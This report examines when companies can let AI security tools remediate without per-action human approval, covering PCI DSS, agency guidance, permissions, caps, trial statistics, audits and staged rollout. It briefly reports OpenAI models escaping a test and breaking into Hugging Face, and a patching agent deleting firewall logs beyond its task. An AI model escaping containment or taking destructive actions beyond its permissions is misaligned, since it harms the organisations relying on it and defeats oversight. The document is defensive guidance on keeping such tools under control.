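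In an ordinary standard change, a person chooses when to use the procedure. An AI security tool makes that choice as well, and it can close the wrong storage bucket even if its script is flawless. The company therefore has to authorise how the tool picks cases as well as the steps it follows.

### Card payments and documented approval

Organisations that handle payment card data have less freedom to remove review. They are subject to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies enforce mainly through contracts. The standard requires written procedures for changes to live systems. These must include the reason for the change, its effect on security, documented approval by authorised people, testing, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails.

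The requirement doesn't specify whether one approval can cover a class of changes. A signed authorisation for the class, plus an automatic record of each change under it, seems compatible with the wording. But an assessor might disagree, so a company should settle this with its assessor before turning on automated remediation. The standard covers systems that store or process card data, or that could affect the security of that data. Patching a payment server is clearly in scope, while deleting a phishing email from an ordinary mailbox probably isn't.

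### What government agencies advise

Government guidance on AI agents is recent and mostly supports the same approach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", which is close to a definition of a standard change.

In the same list, the agency advises human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, this would rule out all automatic remediation, because closing a bucket or deleting an email changes the state of a system. The two recommendations are consistent only if approving a class in advance counts as approval. The agency probably means this, since preapproval would otherwise have no purpose, but a cautious compliance officer could read the advice literally.

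*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives more detailed advice. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and announced it in May. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They want human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as for system resets and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend increasing an agent's independence in steps and reducing it again after failures.

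In July, after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to begin with lower-risk uses. It still encouraged organisations to adopt AI for defence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not finished its own guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft with AI-enabled defence as one of its three subjects. The comment period closed in January 2026, and NIST is still reviewing comments, according to the renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*.

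In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Mandiant consultant Czarniak (2026) argues for a stricter rule, under which AI can speed up triage and recommend a response, but only well-defined, pre-tested workflows should carry it out. A language model could then choose to run the script that closes a bucket, but couldn't write and run a new one. This rule is sensible because fixed scripts are predictable, but it doesn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong bucket.

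All of this is expert advice, not experimental evidence. The agencies don't give a numerical threshold for "low-risk" or say how long a trial should last, so each company has to set both.

### Conditions for dropping approval

The class should be narrow, and fixed rules should decide whether an action belongs to it, using facts that software can look up. For example, a rule could cover buckets in test accounts that nobody outside the company has read in a year. The rules shouldn't depend on whether the AI considers a bucket unimportant, because a model that misjudges a bucket would also exempt it from review. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a suitable order for the rules. The software blocks forbidden actions first, then allows the listed low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person, so an action that nobody anticipated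 still gets reviewed. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

People aren't necessarily good at writing such rules. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an AI agent's work. Rules written in advance stopped fewer of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority than individual approval did, though participants explicitly approved most of those actions when asked about each one. Unlike those participants, a company can test a draft rule on last year's cases to see what the rule would have let through.

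Someone on the ordinary shift should **test the rollback** by reversing a real change and timing how long it takes, because the harm from a wrong fix depends largely on how long it stays in place. PocketOS was offline for over 30 hours even though a backup existed. The change must also still be reversible when someone notices the mistake. If the company keeps deleted emails for 14 days and people usually notice a missing invoice after 30, deletion isn't reversible in practice.

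**Limited permissions.** The tool should have its own credentials, which allow only the approved action. The six agencies describe a patching agent that can write anywhere in the file system. Someone asks it to patch every computer and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. A rule in the agent's instructions might have stopped this, but without permission to delete logs, the agent couldn't have done it. Czarniak recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the code under repair.

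**A cap on simultaneous changes.** Huang and Zhou point out that actions can be safe individually and dangerous together. A limit on the number of actions per day restricts the damage when one fault makes many of them wrong:

**largest loss = daily cap × days until someone notices × cost of each wrong action**

If the cap is ten closures a day and each wrong closure costs $100, a fault that someone notices within a day can cost the company at most $1,000. If the first complaint comes after 60 working days, the loss can reach $60,000. A cap is therefore of limited use against mistakes that stay hidden, and the company needs a way to find those sooner. A system that the AI tool can't alter should enforce the cap.

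After the script closes a bucket, a separate program could check the result by loading the main pages of the company's website and looking for missing images. Rereading the bucket's settings would only confirm that the script ran. The six agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems and giving agents no write access to their own logs.

One named person should sign the rule that removes review, read the audit results and have the authority to restore the approval step. Without such an owner, the rule can stay in force for years after the reasons for it have gone. The owner should also have to renew the rule on a fixed date, perhaps once a year.

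Any class in which outsiders can influence what the tool reads calls for more caution on all of these points.

### How many correct cases are enough

A company also needs evidence that the tool is accurate enough. Suppose it checks a number of the tool's recommendations, n, and finds no errors. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a tool that is sometimes wrong can have a lucky run. The chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the error rate at which this chance falls to 5% as the upper limit, called the 95% upper bound. It comes to about

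**upper bound = 3 / n**

If 300 cases contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. This limit is 3 divided by the number of cases, where 3 is approximately the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05.

In the earlier bucket example, where a wrong closure costs $5,000, review is worth its cost only if the tool's error rate is above about 0.22%. To show that the rate is lower than that, a company needs about 1,400 trial cases with no errors. If the people checking the trial notice only 60% of errors, a true rate of 0.22% looks like 0.13%, and the company needs about 2,300 cases.

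The number depends heavily on what a mistake costs. The next table keeps the other values from the bucket example.

| Cost of a wrong closure | Error rate at which review stops paying | Cases needed without an error | Cases needed if checkers notice 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10.4% | 29 | 48 |
| $500 | 2.1% | 140 | 230 |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | 280 | 460 |
| $5,000 | 0.22% | 1,400 | 2,300 |
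| $50,000 | 0.022% | 14,000 | 23,000 |

A trial can be quite short for an action that really is low-risk. A company could check 29 closures of old test buckets within weeks. But the first column has to be right, and 29 cases are far too few to reveal a rare mistake that costs $490,000, so the class definition and the cap have to rule out such a mistake.

At the other end of the table, where mistakes are expensive, trials become impractical. If each check requires a $40 phone call to the bucket's owner, 1,400 checks cost $56,000. Dropping review saves about $6.50 per correct recommendation, so even if the tool never made a mistake, the company would need about 8,600 more recommendations to recover the money. By contrast, the trial for $100 buckets costs about $1,200, which the company recovers after about 230 recommendations if 2% of them are wrong. So it is usually better to keep review for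 expensive mistakes than to try to prove that they won't happen.

A good tool can also easily fail a trial that allows no errors. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, less than half the threshold, has only a 25% chance of getting 1,400 cases in a row right. A larger trial can allow some errors: about 2,200 cases are needed to allow one, and about 2,900 to allow two. The same tool would have about a 45% chance of passing the 2,900-case trial. The company should choose the number of cases and the permitted errors before it starts. If it keeps extending the trial until the result is good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

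### When 1,400 cases are really 35

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so that one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next. In security data, they often aren't. If 1,400 phishing emails came from 35 campaigns with 40 copies each, the tool made closer to 35 decisions than 1,400, and the upper bound rises from 0.2% to nearly 9%. Buckets that one team created from one template have the same problem. Counting campaigns or templates is safer than counting individual messages or buckets.

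The trial cases also have to resemble the future ones. A trial run in August may contain no year-end tax notices. If 10% of a company's buckets belong to outside partners, a random sample of 1,400 buckets will include only about 140 of them. Even if all 140 answers are correct, the error rate for partner buckets could still be as high as about 2.1%. The company can run a longer trial for partner buckets or, more simply, leave them out of the class.

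An action should count as correct only if someone has verified that it was right. A record of approvals isn't enough. Salerno and colleagues similarly advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Some actions also take time to verify. If partners collect files from a bucket once a quarter, nobody can count a closure as correct after a week unless the owner has confirmed that the bucket is unused.

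The last assumption is that the model stays the same. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says that the company brings in new models after its own evaluations, chooses among them by weighing cost against capability, and documents the choice. That is reasonable for a vendor, but a customer's 1,400 cases come from the old model. A company that closes ten buckets a day needs 140 days to collect that many, so it can't finish the trial if the vendor changes the model every three months.

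### Four stages

A company can move towards automatic action gradually, and each stage can reveal problems that the previous one couldn't.

Removing review from a class of actions begins with a shadow run, which measures how often the tool is wrong without exposing anyone to its mistakes. The tool records what it would do while staff handle the cases as before, and someone later compares its decisions with the verified outcomes. Staff shouldn't see the tool's answer while they work, because it could influence theirs. Many companies already show analysts every recommendation, so they would have to hide the recommendations for a random share of cases.

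Next, the tool carries out each action after a person approves it. This tests what a shadow run can't, such as whether the credentials work, whether the cap holds and whether staff can undo a change. A tool might be right about all 29 test buckets and still fail to close them properly. Most companies that use these tools are at this stage now, and could use the time to test rollback instead of just collecting approvals.

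In the third stage, the tool announces an action, waits, and goes ahead unless someone objects. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The notice should go to whoever is most likely to spot a mistake, who may not be the analyst. For a bucket, that is the team that owns it, because they already know what it is for and the analyst might need an hour to find out.

Silence doesn't prove that the owner agrees, because people ignore automatic messages. A company can test this by sending owners ten closure notices for buckets that are obviously in use, with the closures disabled. If owners object to only six, silence is weak evidence of agreement. The company should tell the owners afterwards that the notices were a test.

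The length of the wait depends on the harm that continues in the meantime. Three days may be fine for a bucket of old press photographs. If strangers can read a bucket of customer records, it may be better to close it at once and phone the owner afterwards. A company should skip this stage for phishing emails, because people can click the link while the tool waits.

Finally, the tool acts without asking, and staff check a random sample of completed actions.

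### What an audit of 50 actions can find

If 2% of actions are wrong and auditors recognise every error they see, the chance of finding at least one in a random 50 is

**1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%**

So auditing 50 actions a day would miss the problem on about one day in three, but would hardly ever miss it for a whole week. The table gives the chance of finding at least one error at several error rates.

| Share of actions that are wrong | One day (50 audits) | Five days (250 audits) | One day, if auditors recognise 60% of errors |
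|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 10% | 42% | 6% |
| 1% | 39% | 92% | 26% |
| 2% | 64% | 99% | 45% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 78% |

An audit of this size will detect that a tool has become much worse, but it is too small to show that a very accurate tool is still very accurate. This is another reason to automate only actions where a 1% or 2% error rate is tolerable.

Auditing also saves a lot of work. If a tool deletes 500 emails a day, auditing 50 of them takes a tenth of the time needed to approve them all, and it doesn't delay the deletions. The auditor can spend several minutes on each case and phone people if necessary. A small company with ten actions a day could check all ten afterwards, which saves no reviewing time but avoids delaying correct fixes.

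The sample has to be random. If the tool chose which actions to check, or staff picked the ones that looked odd, the results wouldn't measure the overall error rate. Staff can still look at odd cases, as long as they count them separately. Where possible, auditors should judge the original evidence before they see what the tool did. They need to check each action while it can still be rolled back.

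An audit finds mistakes only after they happen, so it suits only actions that staff can still undo. It also covers only the actions the tool took. To find attacks that the tool dismissed, staff need to check a separate sample of closed reports.

### What restores review

One error in an audit shouldn't automatically restore review, because the company accepted some errors when it approved the class. It needs to set a limit. Suppose it audits 250 actions a week and restores review whenever it finds three or more errors. A tool with an error rate of 0.22% would reach that limit by chance in about 2% of weeks, compared with 88% of weeks for a tool with an error rate of 2%, assuming that auditors recognise the errors.

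Some events should restore review without waiting for a count:

- A single mistake costs more than the company assumed was possible. The class definition has failed, even if the error rate is low.
- Staff can't reverse an action, or the tool exceeds its cap or its permissions.
- The surroundings change. If the marketing team moves the company's website into what used to be a test account, the old rule for test accounts is no longer safe.
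- The audits stop, or the owner leaves and nobody takes over.
- The model, its instructions or the data it reads change.

Human approval should resume automatically where possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend preset rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If a committee has to meet first, the tool may keep making the same mistake for days. The company also needs enough people to handle the queue when approval resumes, and after a year without a queue it may have forgotten that need.

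After a model update, the company can reuse the verified cases from the first trial to test the new model, which can work through 1,400 of them in an afternoon. To do this, the company must have saved the information the tool had at the time, not just the final answer. Old cases also can't show how the new model handles a kind of email that didn't exist last year. And if engineers keep adjusting the instructions until the model passes, they have in effect given it the answers. A sensible compromise is to replay the old cases, then require approval for a short run of new ones.

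This only works if the company knows about the update. It could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates, or that lets the company stay on one version for a fixed time. If the vendor refuses both, the company should automate only classes for which a short trial is enough, and repeat that trial often.

### Phishing emails

The case for dropping review is strongest for the soft deletion of emails that contain a link already known to be malicious. An email belongs to this class only if its link is on a fixed list, staff can restore the message, and delaying deletion is risky.

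If wrongly deleting a message costs $500 and delaying a correct deletion costs $20, with the other values from the bucket example, review is worth its cost only when the tool is wrong more than about 7.9% of the time. A company could rule out an error rate that high by checking 38 campaigns and finding no errors, counting each campaign once. It should still send messages from its payroll provider, courts and regular suppliers to a person for review.

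A firm with 2,000 employees could lose a message from every mailbox without reaching Microsoft's limit of 10,000 messages. The firm could at least have the system alert an analyst whenever a deletion covers more than 100 mailboxes, so that someone checks it within minutes.

Emails that only resemble one another, such as the payroll provider's tax notice, are a different class, even though the action is the same. A company should keep human review for this class until it has passed its own trial, because correct results on 38 campaigns with known malicious links are no evidence about it.

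### Storage buckets

Simon's 2024 list includes public storage buckets among the problems that software can already fix automatically. That category is too broad, because the right action depends on the bucket.

The company can drop review for buckets in test accounts that contain no live data and that nobody outside the company has read in a full year. After a trial of about 30 to 50 cases, the tool could notify the owner, wait three days and block public access to the bucket. Its credentials should let it change the public-access settings but not delete anything, and a cap of ten buckets a day would limit the damage from a fault in the traffic logs.

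A person should still review the closure of any bucket that sits behind a website, that partners use, or whose purpose nobody knows. A wrong closure could cost thousands of dollars, and the trial needed to justify automation would cost more than it saved. The reviewer should have time to phone the owner.

Simon also warns that automatic fixes can leave the cause in place. Suppose a deployment script opens a bucket to the public every time the company updates its software. The tool closes the bucket each night, the script opens it each morning, and the dashboard shows a growing number of successful fixes. A simple rule would refer any reopened bucket to a person, who can correct the script.

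The company may not need the tool for new buckets. The six agencies suggest considering whether a repetitive task can be reduced or eliminated before giving it to an agent. An administrator could block public access for a whole account and grant exceptions on request. Few buckets would then be open, and each would have a known owner and purpose.

### Library updates

People should keep reviewing fixes that an AI agent writes. Each fix is new code, so these fixes don't form a narrow class. A thousand good fixes to small programs are weak evidence that the next fix to a billing system will be good. Agent-written fixes also fail Czarniak's test, because nobody has tested the workflow that the agent just wrote.

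The agent can still do nearly all the work before approval. Oliveira says customers can group fixes and decide how fast they arrive, so an agent doesn't have to deliver 2,000 proposals overnight. A team that can properly review 20 changes a day should ask for that many.

Many libraries use version numbers in which a change to the last number means a repair with no new features. As a small exception, a company could let a fixed-rule updater install these repairs without approval if the program has good tests, the update doesn't alter a database, and the new version goes to a few servers first. Library developers sometimes break this convention, so the tests and the gradual release are essential. If the update affects a payment server, the company should first settle the PCI DSS question with its assessor.
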